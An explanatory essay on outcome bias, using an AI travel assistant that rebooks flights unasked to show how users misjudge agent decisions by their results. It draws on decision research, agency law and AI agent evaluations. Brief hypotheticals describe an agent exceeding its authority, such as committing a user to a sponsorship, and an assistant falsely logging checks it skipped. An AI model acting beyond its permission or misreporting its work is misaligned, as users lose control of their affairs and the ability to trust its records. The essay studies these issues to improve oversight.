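# Outcome bias in judging an AI assistant's decision to act without being asked

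## The difference between a good decision and a good result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of its result, even though the result adds nothing to what the rater knows about the decision. Psychologists have mostly looked for it in ratings of people, such as doctors who go ahead with a risky operation. It is also relevant to AI assistants, many of which now act as agents, programs with access to a person's email, calendar or bank card that carry out tasks on their own and sometimes do things nobody asked for. By the time the user judges such an action, they usually know how it turned out.

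Suppose a woman is flying to a conference with a connection. Her assistant, which has access to her travel accounts, receives a notice that her first flight is running three hours late, so she will probably miss the connection. Without asking her, it moves her to a later connecting flight and pushes back her hotel booking. In the reasonable version, the assistant first checks the fare rules, which allow free changes on the day of travel, and finds only a few seats left on the later flight. In the reckless version, it makes the same changes without checking the fare rules, so it hasn't ruled out that changing the ticket will make it worthless.

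Either version can end well or badly. The careful rebooking goes wrong if the airline cancels the later flight because of a mechanical fault and the connection she gave up leaves so late that she would have caught it. If her ticket happens to be flexible, the careless rebooking gets her there that evening with nothing to pay, and she may never learn that the assistant skipped the check.

| What the assistant did | How it ended | Was it a good bet? | Verdict of a judge who goes by results |
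|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the fare rules | She arrives that evening at no extra cost | Yes | Good |
| Checked the fare rules | The airline cancels the new flight and she spends the night at the airport | Yes | Bad (mistaken) |
| Did not check | She arrives that evening at no extra cost | No | Good (mistaken) |
| Did not check | The ticket loses its value and she buys another | No | Bad |

A judge who goes by results gets the two middle rows wrong, and gets the other two right only because the result happened to match the quality of the decision. If the judge is the user, she might cut off the assistant's access after bad luck or let it do more after good luck.

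The word "bet" comes from decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with the standard statement of the idea, by the psychologist Ward Edwards, that judging a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The odds are how likely each result was, and the stakes are how much each would have mattered. Decision quality is how good a choice was given the odds, the stakes and the authority the decision-maker had at the time. The table leaves out authority, which needs its own discussion below.

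### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, which is a mistake about probability. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as the belief, after the result is known, that an event was easier to predict than it was. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency, but after he wins, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%.

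Outcome bias is a mistake about how good a choice was, and a judge can make it even with the probabilities exactly right. The traveller stuck at the airport shows hindsight bias if she now thinks anyone could have seen the cancellation coming. She shows outcome bias if she agrees that a cancellation was very unlikely but still rates the assistant's decision lower because of it.

The same person can make both mistakes at once. Baron and Hershey describe two ways a bad result can lower a judge's rating of a decision. It can make the judge think the result was likely all along, or it can lower the rating directly. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) studied how the two relate, using answers from 282 British and German volunteers recruited about two weeks after the 2012 Games closed. The volunteers were asked how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable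 that had been, and how good the decision to give them to London was. Those who thought the Games a greater success rated the decision higher, by about 0.6 of a point for each point on a four-point scale. Foreseeability had its own, weaker link to the rating (0.15 in Britain, 0.23 in Germany), and there was no sign that success raised ratings by making the outcome seem more foreseeable. These are correlations, so they cannot show that the result changed anyone's mind. People who favoured London from the start may also have enjoyed the Games more. But the findings do suggest that a judge who overcame one bias could still have the other.

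It is still reasonable to learn from results. Roese and Vohs consider it sensible to use knowledge of a result to plan the next step, but a mistake to use it to grade someone who did not have it. In their example, a patient sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks clean to the naked eye, after a later X-ray has plainly shown the growth. The second image should guide treatment now, but it is very weak evidence about whether the first doctor was careless. Similarly, a traveller who learns from a bad result that her employer buys tickets that do not allow changes should tell the assistant before the next trip.

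### What the judge has to know

Outcome bias is harder to show than it seems. Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew when deciding. Judge Information is what only the judge knows when judging, which normally includes the result. Joint Information is what both knew. In the flight example, the notice of the delay is Joint Information if the airline also sent it to the traveller. Whether the assistant looked up the fare rules is Actor Information, because it is recorded in a log that the traveller may never open.

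Actor information, which the assistant has and the person judging it lacks, can make it reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Suppose the traveller knows only that her ticket has lost its value and that she must buy another. She doesn't know whether the assistant checked anything before it acted, and a lost ticket is much more likely if it didn't. Her low rating then reflects a sensible guess about what the assistant did. Baron and Hershey agree that when we know only the outcome, it is reasonable to start by supposing that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision.

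An experimenter who wants to show outcome bias has to give the judge everything relevant that the actor knew. All the Actor Information then becomes Joint Information, and the result is the only thing the judge knows that the actor didn't. If the ratings still change with the result, the result can't be a legitimate clue to what the actor knew, because the judge already has that information. Baron and Hershey gave judges this information in their experiments on medical decisions and gambles by stating the odds.

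Many studies do not meet this condition, a complaint Hershey and Baron made in 1992 about research on "judgment by outcomes". Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that judging this way rests on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is to reason from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Here, that means inferring a bad decision from a bad result because bad decisions lead to bad results. The inference fails as a proof, but a bad result does seem to be evidence of a bad decision, so long as bad decisions turn out badly more often than good ones do. The next section uses numbers to work out how far a single result should change anyone's judgment. Lipshitz also argues that judgment by outcomes can be studied whether or not it is a bias, which is a fair point, since a company loses users who abandon a careful assistant after one bad result whether or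 not they are biased.

Even in a properly run experiment, judges may not believe what they are told about the actor's knowledge. Baron and Hershey still count the resulting judgment as biased if the judge has no good reason for the disbelief. A user may have a good reason to doubt an assistant's own account of what it checked, so it is less clear that the user's judgment is biased.

The other complication is that the user knows things, besides the result, that the assistant did not. Perhaps the traveller would happily have stayed the night with a sister in the city where she changes planes. It would be unfair to blame an assistant that had no way of finding this out, but an assistant can usually send a message. If she could have replied before the seats ran out, then not asking was part of the decision, and a judge may count it against the assistant whatever happened afterwards.

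The wording of the question matters too. Blank and colleagues point out that "decision" can refer to the process of deciding or to the whole event, including its outcome. People naturally say that ordering the fish was a good decision because the fish was delicious, and they aren't making an error. A user who calls the rebooking "a bad decision" may mean only that she wishes it had not happened. Baron and Hershey tried to avoid this ambiguity by asking participants to rate the quality of thinking that went into the choice.

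Baron and Hershey discuss a 1966 study by Elaine Walster in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They do not count such findings as outcome bias. It is often hard to know what a person knew, and the severity of the harm is some clue to how negligent they were, so it can make sense to punish worse consequences more heavily as a general rule. An experiment that measures only how much blame participants think an assistant deserves therefore leaves open whether they misjudged the decision.

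### Odds and permission

A rebooking can be an excellent bet, given the odds and the stakes, without the assistant being authorized to make it. Authorization depends on what the user has permitted.

The law has long dealt with the question of whether someone had authority to act for another person. Under the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law on the subject, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal (the person it acts for) wants it to do so, based on what the principal has communicated. The agent also has a duty to act only within that authority. Both rules apply to the agent's position when it acts, and their wording makes no exception for agents who overstep and make the principal money. These rules were written for people and organizations, so they serve as an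 analogy for software.

An agent's authority extends beyond explicit instructions to acts that are "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants, as the agent reasonably understands it. Open Casebook, a site with free law textbooks, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. It would be absurd to require separate permission for each turn of the wrench, or to read the request as permission to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering the parts is presumably permitted. AI developers have to draw a similar line. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says that a model carrying out tasks should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

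For the traveller, much depends on what she has told the assistant. "Get me to the conference by Tuesday, whatever it takes" probably covers the new flight, but a request to copy her flights into her calendar does not. If she has said never to change a booking without asking, the assistant should not change it, however carefully it has checked the fare rules.

Legal systems that descend from Roman law also have rules for someone who steps in without permission, under the name *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs. According to the legal scholar De Vos in *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* (1988), the volunteer can recover expenses "whether the affair turned out well or ill", provided that the intervention was usefully begun. This rule clearly guards against outcome bias. The Roman jurists had in mind cases such as a man who repairs a building that later burns down.

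Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, reports that some versions of the test require an intervention to fit the owner's will as well as be useful, and that volunteers who misjudge the owner's interests cannot recover their costs merely because they were careful. The rule on costs is harsher than judging the quality of the decision, which depends only on what the volunteer could have known. Jansen also describes a line of thought, starting in the eighteenth century, that limits the doctrine to preventing harm, since nobody has to put up with interference that is merely useful. Taking one of the last seats on the only remaining flight might meet that standard, but swapping the traveller's hotel for a nicer one because a discount came up would not.

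The table assumed that the assistant was allowed to rebook. If the traveller had forbidden it, all four cases are bad decisions, and the unchecked ones are worse than the others. Someone who judges by results would then be wrong about both cases that ended well, including the one in which the assistant checked everything. The traveller may well be pleased to have arrived on time and forgive the breach, but that doesn't change what the assistant was allowed to do when it acted. The later studies of AI systems that go beyond their instructions address how much users actually care about permission.

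### How the experiments are built

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short scenario, with details varied at random, and rate what happened. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical scenario, taken from Baron and Hershey. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of those who have it. He or his physician decides to go ahead, and participants then read whether the operation succeeded or failed.

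In a between-participants design, each person reads only one version, and the researchers compare the groups. In a within-participants design, each person rates several versions. This makes small effects easier to detect but also tends to shrink them, because people remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. Aiyer and colleagues chose the between-participants design partly because it is closer to real life, where a judge, like the traveller, sees only one ending.

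Researchers usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a gap of 0.3 points between the groups gives a d of 0.2, which is small by convention, and a gap of 1.2 points gives 0.8, which is large. In within-participants studies, researchers often divide instead by the standard deviation of each person's difference between versions, so d values from the two designs are not directly comparable.

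## What one good or bad result tells a user

Made-up numbers for the flight example show how much one trip should change the traveller's mind. Suppose the version that checks the fare rules saves her 30 minutes nine times in ten, and she loses 60 minutes the tenth time, when the new flight goes wrong. The version that skips the check saves her 30 minutes only seven times in ten. The other three times, her ticket loses its value and she spends 200 minutes getting another.

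Averages over many trips show which version is the better bet:

- With the check: 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60 = +21 minutes per trip
- Without the check: 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 200 = −39 minutes per trip

Someone who judges only by results condemns the reasonable assistant on 10% of its trips and approves of the reckless one on 70%. A traveller who used each version for half of her trips would misjudge the assistant on 40% of them. Seven in eight of those mistakes would be undeserved approval, although people who worry about outcome bias tend to think of unfair blame.

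### Guessing which assistant she has

Calling these verdicts mistakes assumes that the judge knows which version made the booking, and the traveller often doesn't. If she can't see the log and thinks the two versions equally likely, she can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely she is to have each one. Among 200 travellers, 100 with each version, 90 users of the careful version and 70 users of the reckless one are pleased after one trip. A pleased traveller therefore has a 90 in 160 chance, or 56%, of having the careful version. Ten users of the careful version and 30 of the reckless one are unhappy, so an unhappy traveller has a 75% chance of having the reckless version.

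A good trip should therefore hardly change her mind, but a bad one should change it a fair amount, and this difference isn't outcome bias.

One good trip isn't enough reason to let the assistant carry on. Before any trip, her average is −9 minutes, halfway between +21 and −39. One good trip raises it only to −5, and it takes three in a row to bring it above zero.

Being 95% sure takes far longer, because she needs odds of 19 to 1. Each good trip multiplies the odds that she has the careful version by 9/7, and each bad trip divides them by three, so one bad trip cancels more than four good ones. Twelve good trips in a row would be enough, but the careful version produces such a run only 28% of the time. On average she needs about 25 results if she has the careful version and about 20 if she has the reckless one. If her flights go wrong four times a year, that takes five or six years, and the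 maker will probably have changed the software several times by then.

If the user can see in the log that the assistant checked the fare rules, she learns nothing more about the decision from the result. She lost an hour, but she already knew there was a 10% chance of that. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Someone who knows nothing about a deck can learn about its mix of colours by drawing from it, but they learn nothing about the mix by drawing from a deck they know is ordinary and putting the card back each time.

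In the last of their five experiments, Baron asked 111 students in his class to imagine that another student was choosing a deck for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black cards. In one version, the other student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a loss but a poor choice after a win, because drawing a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards.

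The participants judged the other student by the winnings. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the other student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. In this case, judging by results led them to trust the worse decision-maker.

### Rare, large losses

The reckless assistant fails often enough that the traveller will eventually notice. An assistant that fails rarely but very badly is much harder to catch. A third version, for example, rebooks through whichever website is cheapest without checking that the site is genuine. It saves her 30 minutes on 99 trips in 100. On the other trip, the site is a fraud, and she spends two working weeks (4,800 minutes) sorting things out with her bank and replacing her passport. On average, she loses about 18 minutes per trip.

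This assistant has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trips without a bad result, against 12% for the careful version. If she were equally likely to have either one, then by Bayes' rule 20 good trips would make it 87% likely that she had the dangerous one. A spotless record is evidence that she doesn't have the careful assistant, because careful rebookings go wrong more often.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe the same problem in finance. A man they call Oz opens a fund with $100 million from investors. He sells about 111 contracts for $100,000 each, and each contract pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year. He keeps all the money in government bills that earn 4%. In nine years out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund is up 15.5%. When it does happen, he has to pay the buyers, and the investors get back only $4.5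 million. Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a crash, and he can expect more than $19 million in fees over those years. His investors will probably never discover that he has no skill.

The paper also proves that a manager with no ability can copy any run of above-market returns with a probability of one divided by the factor by which that run beats the market. Beating the market by 10% a year for five years means beating it by a factor of about 1.61, so an unskilled manager can do it 62% of the time. In the later journal version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. They think postponing or reclaiming bonuses will not stop the abuse unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Oz chooses his scheme for the fees,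 but an assistant might fall into a similar pattern without anyone intending it if its maker adjusted it to please users from one trip to the next.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, the highest risk still compatible with that record (at the usual 95% level) is 3/*n*. After 100 bookings without fraud, the chance of fraud on each booking could still be 3%. The third assistant is worth having only if fraud occurs in fewer than about one in 160 bookings, and a user would need about 480 bookings without fraud to establish that.

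### Keeping or dropping an assistant by its latest result

Few users will do this arithmetic. A simpler rule is to keep an assistant until it lets you down and then drop it. The table starts with 100 travellers using each version and assumes they all follow this rule.

| Version | Average per trip | Still in use after 5 trips | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the fare rules | +21 minutes | 59 | 35 | 12 |
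| Skips the fare rules | −39 minutes | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Skips checking the website | −18 minutes | 95 | 90 | 82 |

The rule quickly removes the assistant that skips the fare rules. But it also removes 41 of the 100 careful ones within five trips, and by the twentieth trip most of the assistants still in use are ones that will eventually hand someone's passport details to a fraudster. The average value of an assistant still in use rises from −12 minutes per trip at the start to −7 after five trips, then falls to −13 after 20.

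In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model each competitor's performance as its skill plus random noise, with no special role for risky behaviour. They found that as selection by results gets tougher, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall.

Switching assistants whenever a trip goes wrong does somewhat better. A traveller who does this with the careful assistant and the one that ignores fare rules takes 75% of her trips with the careful one. She gains an average of 6 minutes per trip, compared with losing 9 if she tossed a coin each time and gaining 21 if she knew which assistant was which. But if the other assistant is the one that skips checking the website, she takes 91% of her trips with it and loses an average of 15 minutes per trip.

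She is also less likely to discover one kind of mistake than the other. If she drops a careful assistant after bad luck, she collects no more evidence about it and never finds out that she was wrong, but if she keeps a reckless one after good luck, later trips will probably correct her. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and show that learners who repeat whatever succeeded become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, such as letting an assistant act without being asked. An assistant that never rebooks anything on its own initiative will never be dropped over a failed rebooking, even though it doesn't save the 21 minutes per trip that the careful version would have saved.

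AI agents can do the same thing to themselves. Some write down lessons from their own runs and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what happens when the lesson comes from bad luck, using 256 invented office tasks and 11 AI models. Each task had two tools. One had worked 80–93% of the time over at least 180 runs, and the other had worked 50–70% of the time. One more failure barely changes a record like the first tool's. For example, a tool with 204 successes in 240 runs drops from 85.0% to 84.6%.

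A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model, given the full record, then chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when its memory contained the lesson and 0.4% of the time when it contained an irrelevant note instead.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because a recent failure can mean that something has just broken and the old record is out of date. Half of the tasks included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled this out. In those tasks the lessons shifted choices by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 in the tasks where the record left the question open. The traveller faces the same question after a cancelled flight, since a strike by the airline's crews would also change the odds for her next trip.

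### The case for judging by results

Most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned agreed that results should not count when rating a decision. But there are good reasons why people so often judge decisions by results anyway.

A user may have little besides the result to go on, and results are especially useful, as Baron and Hershey note, when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. An assistant could falsely report that it had checked the fare rules, but it would have a harder time hiding a worthless ticket. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, adds that people who judge by expected value can cheat, perhaps without noticing, by adjusting their estimates until the option they prefer comes out best.

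Penalties for bad results can also make people careful even when nobody finds out what they did. Suppose an assistant's maker had to compensate the traveller for every minute she lost to a rebooking. The maker would owe compensation for an average of 6 minutes per trip (0.1 × 60) if the assistant checked the fare rules, and 60 minutes (0.3 × 200) if it didn't. The maker would therefore add the check as long as it cost less than 54 minutes' worth of compensation per trip.

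The law already works this way in places. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American courts in the mid-twentieth century made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, because injured people found such proof so hard to obtain. Courts have since moved back towards asking about carelessness in cases about a product's design or warnings. But the article considers strict liability a workable option for AI systems, whose complexity makes it hard to establish who did what wrong.

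Tomasik's essay explains when feedback from results can be trusted. In one example, a girl named Mariko kills the fish her family catches, as quickly as she can, so that they don't suffocate. One time in a hundred she misses and makes things worse. If she scores +1 for each quick death and −1 for each miss, against 0 for leaving the fish to suffocate, she will average +0.98, and over a season she will learn from the results alone to carry on. Results are a good guide when there are many trials and each failure is small, but a poor one when there are only a few trials or a single failure would be a disaster. When the odds are already known, results add only noise.

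A company that sees a million rebookings can reasonably judge its assistant by the results, but four a year are too few for a traveller to do the same.

The penalties also give the maker a reason to stop the assistant from rebooking at all. In the example above, the maker is penalized for failures and gets nothing for successes, so it is still penalized 6 minutes per trip with the careful version. Tomasik raises a similar problem with employees, who dislike risk. Many would take a certain $90,000 over a gamble that pays anything from $50,000 to $150,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Paying people strictly by results therefore costs the employer extra. It may also lead someone who did everything right but had bad luck to stop trying.

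In an earlier essay, *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, Tomasik treats moral judgment, like punishment, as a tool for changing future behaviour. On that view, the right amount of blame for a failed rebooking is the amount that improves future rebookings, and blaming a careful assistant for a cancelled flight doesn't improve them.

### When the assistant's information is on record

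These arguments depend heavily on the judge being unable to see what the decision-maker knew. That is normal with a human adviser, but an AI agent often leaves a detailed record. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for handling injury claims that involve AI agents, would use as the main evidence a complete, timestamped log of the user's inputs and the agent's outputs, tool use and intermediate reasoning. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking slots at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The court would look at the instruction, the negotiations and the on-screen warnings, and would ask above all whether the user had a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. The answer doesn't depend on whether the sponsorship paid off. *Operational Agency* (2026) would let a developer defend itself with such evidence,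 using a system's design, safety features and logged outputs to show that it had taken proper care.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a user can learn from a log. Suppose that 99% of the careful version's logs contain an entry showing a fare check, and that 5% of the reckless version's logs contain the same entry falsely. A traveller who began at 50–50 and finds the entry can be 95% sure that she has the careful version, about as sure as 12 good trips in a row would make her. If the next trip then goes badly, her confidence drops only to 87%. But if half of the reckless version's logs contain the false entry, finding it raises her confidence to just 66%, and one bad trip lowers it to 40%. So a log weakens the case for judging by results only to the extent that the log is reliable.

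Some researchers who test AI agents already try to keep results from influencing how they judge an agent's conduct. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for finding unsafe configurations of personal agents, instructs graders to score process and outcome separately because "a lucky outcome does not redeem an unsafe process". It also warns against marking an agent down simply for acting without confirmation. The lack of confirmation matters only if the action goes well beyond the original task in scope, risk or how hard it is to undo.

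*AURA-Eval* (2026) tests decisions without their outcomes. It cuts off the record of an agent's work where a risky decision comes up, then asks the model under test for its next thought and action. Leading models chose an unsafe action in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, and in 27–40% when there wasn't. Judging by final results could have hidden that difference, because an unsafe action often does no harm.

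*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a complete log may be unintelligible to the user or may never reach the body that could order a remedy. A log may also omit some of what shaped the decision. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents reached different conclusions from the same data, and warns that their decisions may rest on prior beliefs that appear neither in the task nor in the record. For example, an assistant that assumes most tickets are flexible might check the fare rules less thoroughly without recording that assumption. Only a pattern of results or a deliberate test would reveal it.

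### Moral luck

Some philosophers think results can properly change how much blame a person deserves, even when the judge knows everything the person knew. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, but only slightly if no child appears, although his negligence is the same. Nagel uses the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we still judge people for things that depend partly on factors outside their control. The opposing idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, is that people are open to moral judgment only for what is under their control. Nagel finds both ideas compelling and offers no way to reconcile them.

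Accepting moral luck would not justify blaming the careful assistant for a cancelled flight. Nagel's driver has nothing to reproach himself with if he was entirely without fault, however terrible he feels. Blame for negligence seems to Nagel to follow the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result, which is zero when there is no fault. Moral luck would allow blaming the reckless assistant more if the ticket turns out to be worthless than if it turns out to be flexible.

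Choices under deep uncertainty are harder to judge. Nagel thinks a revolution's failure can change the overall verdict on it from good to bad. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art and cannot know whether he will succeed. Williams wrote that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*). Unlike Gauguin, an assistant that rebooks a flight usually has some idea of the odds. Even for revolutions, Nagel allows that one can also assess the decision by what was knowable at the time, and outcome bias distorts that assessment.

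People who reject moral luck often explain its appeal with reasoning much like the Bayesian calculation above. We seldom know how determined a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence of determination, so we judge the successful one more harshly. If we knew that two attackers had identical intentions, they argue, we would stop treating them differently. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman also distinguishes how many things people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. In his view, a successful murderer is responsible for a death but is no more blameworthy than an unsuccessful one.

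*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines the degree of blame as a number. It is the probability, before the action, that the action would lead to the bad result, minus the probability that the best alternative would have done so. This difference shrinks if the alternative would have burdened the actor heavily. Skipping the fare check carries a 30% chance of a worthless ticket, and checking carries none. Since checking takes almost no effort, the reckless assistant's blameworthiness is about 0.3, whether or not the traveller's ticket turned out to be flexible.

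## Experiments on judgments of human decision-makers

People judge each other's decisions partly by how they turn out, even when researchers tell them the exact odds. Most of the experiments that show this are about doctors, and the participants are bystanders reading about strangers. A user judging her own AI assistant's decision has gained or lost something from it, which might make her harsher or more forgiving than a bystander.

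### Medical decisions with known odds

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in whether the treatment worked. On average, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher. They rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart bypass, which kills 8% of patients, 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The average rating therefore fell from about 1 (correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too) to about 0 (the two decisions are equally good).

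The average probably understates the effect, because many students who had already rated one version repeated their answer for the other. They rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%.

The gap was widest, at about 1.2 points, when a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall. There was no gap in a case about a foot infection, where the physician ordered a worthless test and then gave an antibiotic that either worked or didn't. Perhaps the students relied on the outcome most when the odds didn't favor either choice, but 20 students are too few to tell.

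Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count in judging a decision. Seven said no, though they had rated successful cases higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said that results had not influenced them, but they had rated the successful cases 0.29 to 1.43 points higher.

### Why the result changes the rating

Baron and Hershey suspected that a decision's outcome changes which arguments a judge notices. A death on the operating table brings the risk of death to mind, and that risk may stay in mind when the judge tries to look at the decision afresh. They tested this on 41 students in their second experiment. After rating each decision from −30 to 30, the students rated the importance of four arguments. One was that the operation might kill the patient, which would be worse than living ten more years. If Baron and Hershey were right, the students would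 rate the arguments for operating as more important after a success than after a death.

When a physician had chosen surgery, the students weighted the arguments differently depending on the result. When the patient had chosen it, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, they gave the arguments roughly the same weight whatever the result, but still rated the successful decisions about four points higher. Baron and Hershey could not explain this discrepancy and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the effect. A traveller might therefore weigh the case for and against rebooking just as she would have beforehand, and still rate the assistant lower if the rebooking left her at the airport overnight.

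Some students' comments in a later experiment suggest other causes of outcome bias. A few students treated luck as a trait of the doctor, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others followed the usually sensible rule that a bad result is a sign of a bad decision, although Baron and Hershey had designed the cases so that the outcome gave no evidence about the quality of the decision.

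### Judging the choice to hold back

An assistant also makes a decision when it sees a chance to act and leaves things alone. The third experiment is relevant because it included options that people turned down. It had forty participants, who were told that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event, rate choices between simple gambles. In one story, a man can take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300 for visiting a holiday property, and he will learn the gamble's outcome either way.

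| What he chose | How the gamble came out | Average rating (−30 to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| The certain $200 | It would have paid nothing | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | It would have paid $300 | 9.3 |
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |

Across four sets of gambles like this one, people who gambled were rated 9.9 points higher when they won than when they lost. For people who declined, the result of the gamble they had turned down changed the rating by 5.0 points, so outcomes also affected judgments of caution, but about half as much.

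Participants also generally preferred caution. The gamble in the table is worth $240 on average, yet the man who took the certain $200 scored higher than the man who gambled and won, even when the gamble he refused would have paid. The same was true in the two other sets that offered a certain sum. The exception was a set in which both options were unlikely to pay, where the man who chose the less likely one and won scored highest.

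This suggests that an assistant would lose less by holding back than by acting and failing. The traveller can sometimes see what she missed, since the departure boards show whether the later flight left on time and whether she would have caught her original connection. More often, people never learn what they missed. Baron and Hershey used gambles partly because in medicine people usually don't learn what the other choice would have brought. The parallel isn't exact, because the man in the story has to pick one of two offers, whereas an assistant that holds back leaves a booking as the traveller made it.

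Holding back doesn't always look careful. In one case from the second experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. Even a positive X-ray would raise her chance of cancer only to about 17%, so the test cannot change the treatment, and it has costs and dangers. Students rated the physician who rightly skipped it −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated the physician who ordered it 16.8 and 11.2. Their mistaken belief that a good doctor runs tests affected their ratings more than the outcome did. Judgments of the assistant probably depend just as much on whether a traveller would see rebooking or waiting as the careful choice.

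Every case in these experiments came with a result, so none of them shows whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) added a version with no result. Forty-six parents of young children rated four decisions from 1 (the worst possible) to 7 (the best possible), in two sessions a week apart. In every story, a couple refuses to follow an authority figure's advice about their child.

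| What the advice was about | Bad result | No result given | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for first grade | 3.22 | 4.37 | 5.00 |
| Car sickness | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.83 |
| Recreational sport | 2.85 | 3.61 | 5.20 |
| Vaccination | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.76 |

On average, a bad result lowered the rating by 0.85 points and a good one raised it by 0.76, so these parents gave about as much undeserved credit as undeserved blame. The exception was vaccination, where they thought refusing was a very poor decision and a child who came to no harm improved the rating by only 0.4 points. Damnjanović and colleagues had expected the strongest bias for the most important decisions and found the reverse, but they used only one story of each kind, so they can't separate a decision's importance from the other details of its story. The result seems to affect the rating less when people already have a firm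 view of the decision. A traveller who feels strongly that nobody should touch her bookings might likewise not rate an assistant any higher because its rebooking worked.

### Competence and trust

A user's poor rating of one rebooking does little harm to a careful assistant, but it matters more if she also expects the next one to go badly. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, 29 students predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). They were asked to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a doctor.

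The instructions ruled out the sensible reasons for counting the result. The patient could not decide and had asked for the physician's advice, other staff carried out the operation, and the physician knew nothing that the students did not. Baron and Hershey also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that results should count. The remaining students still rated physicians 3.4 points more competent after a success than after a failure, and rated their decisions 2.9 points higher on the scale from −30 to 30. Students whose competence ratings shifted more with the result also tended to shift their decision ratings more (the correlation was 0.85). These shifts are small, but each came from learning a single result.

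The fifth experiment, with the two decks of cards, measured trust through a price list. The students said whether they would let a classmate choose for them at each price, from being paid $5 by the experimenter to allow it, then $3, and so on down to paying $5 themselves. They filled in the list before and after reading about the classmate's two choices. Two of the four groups read about a classmate who drew from the ordinary deck and then tried the unknown one. This time the first card gave no useful information, so the second choice was equally good after a win or a loss. Of the 27 students who read about wins, five became more willing to let the classmate choose and none became less willing. Of the 26 who read about losses, two became more willing and eight became less willing.

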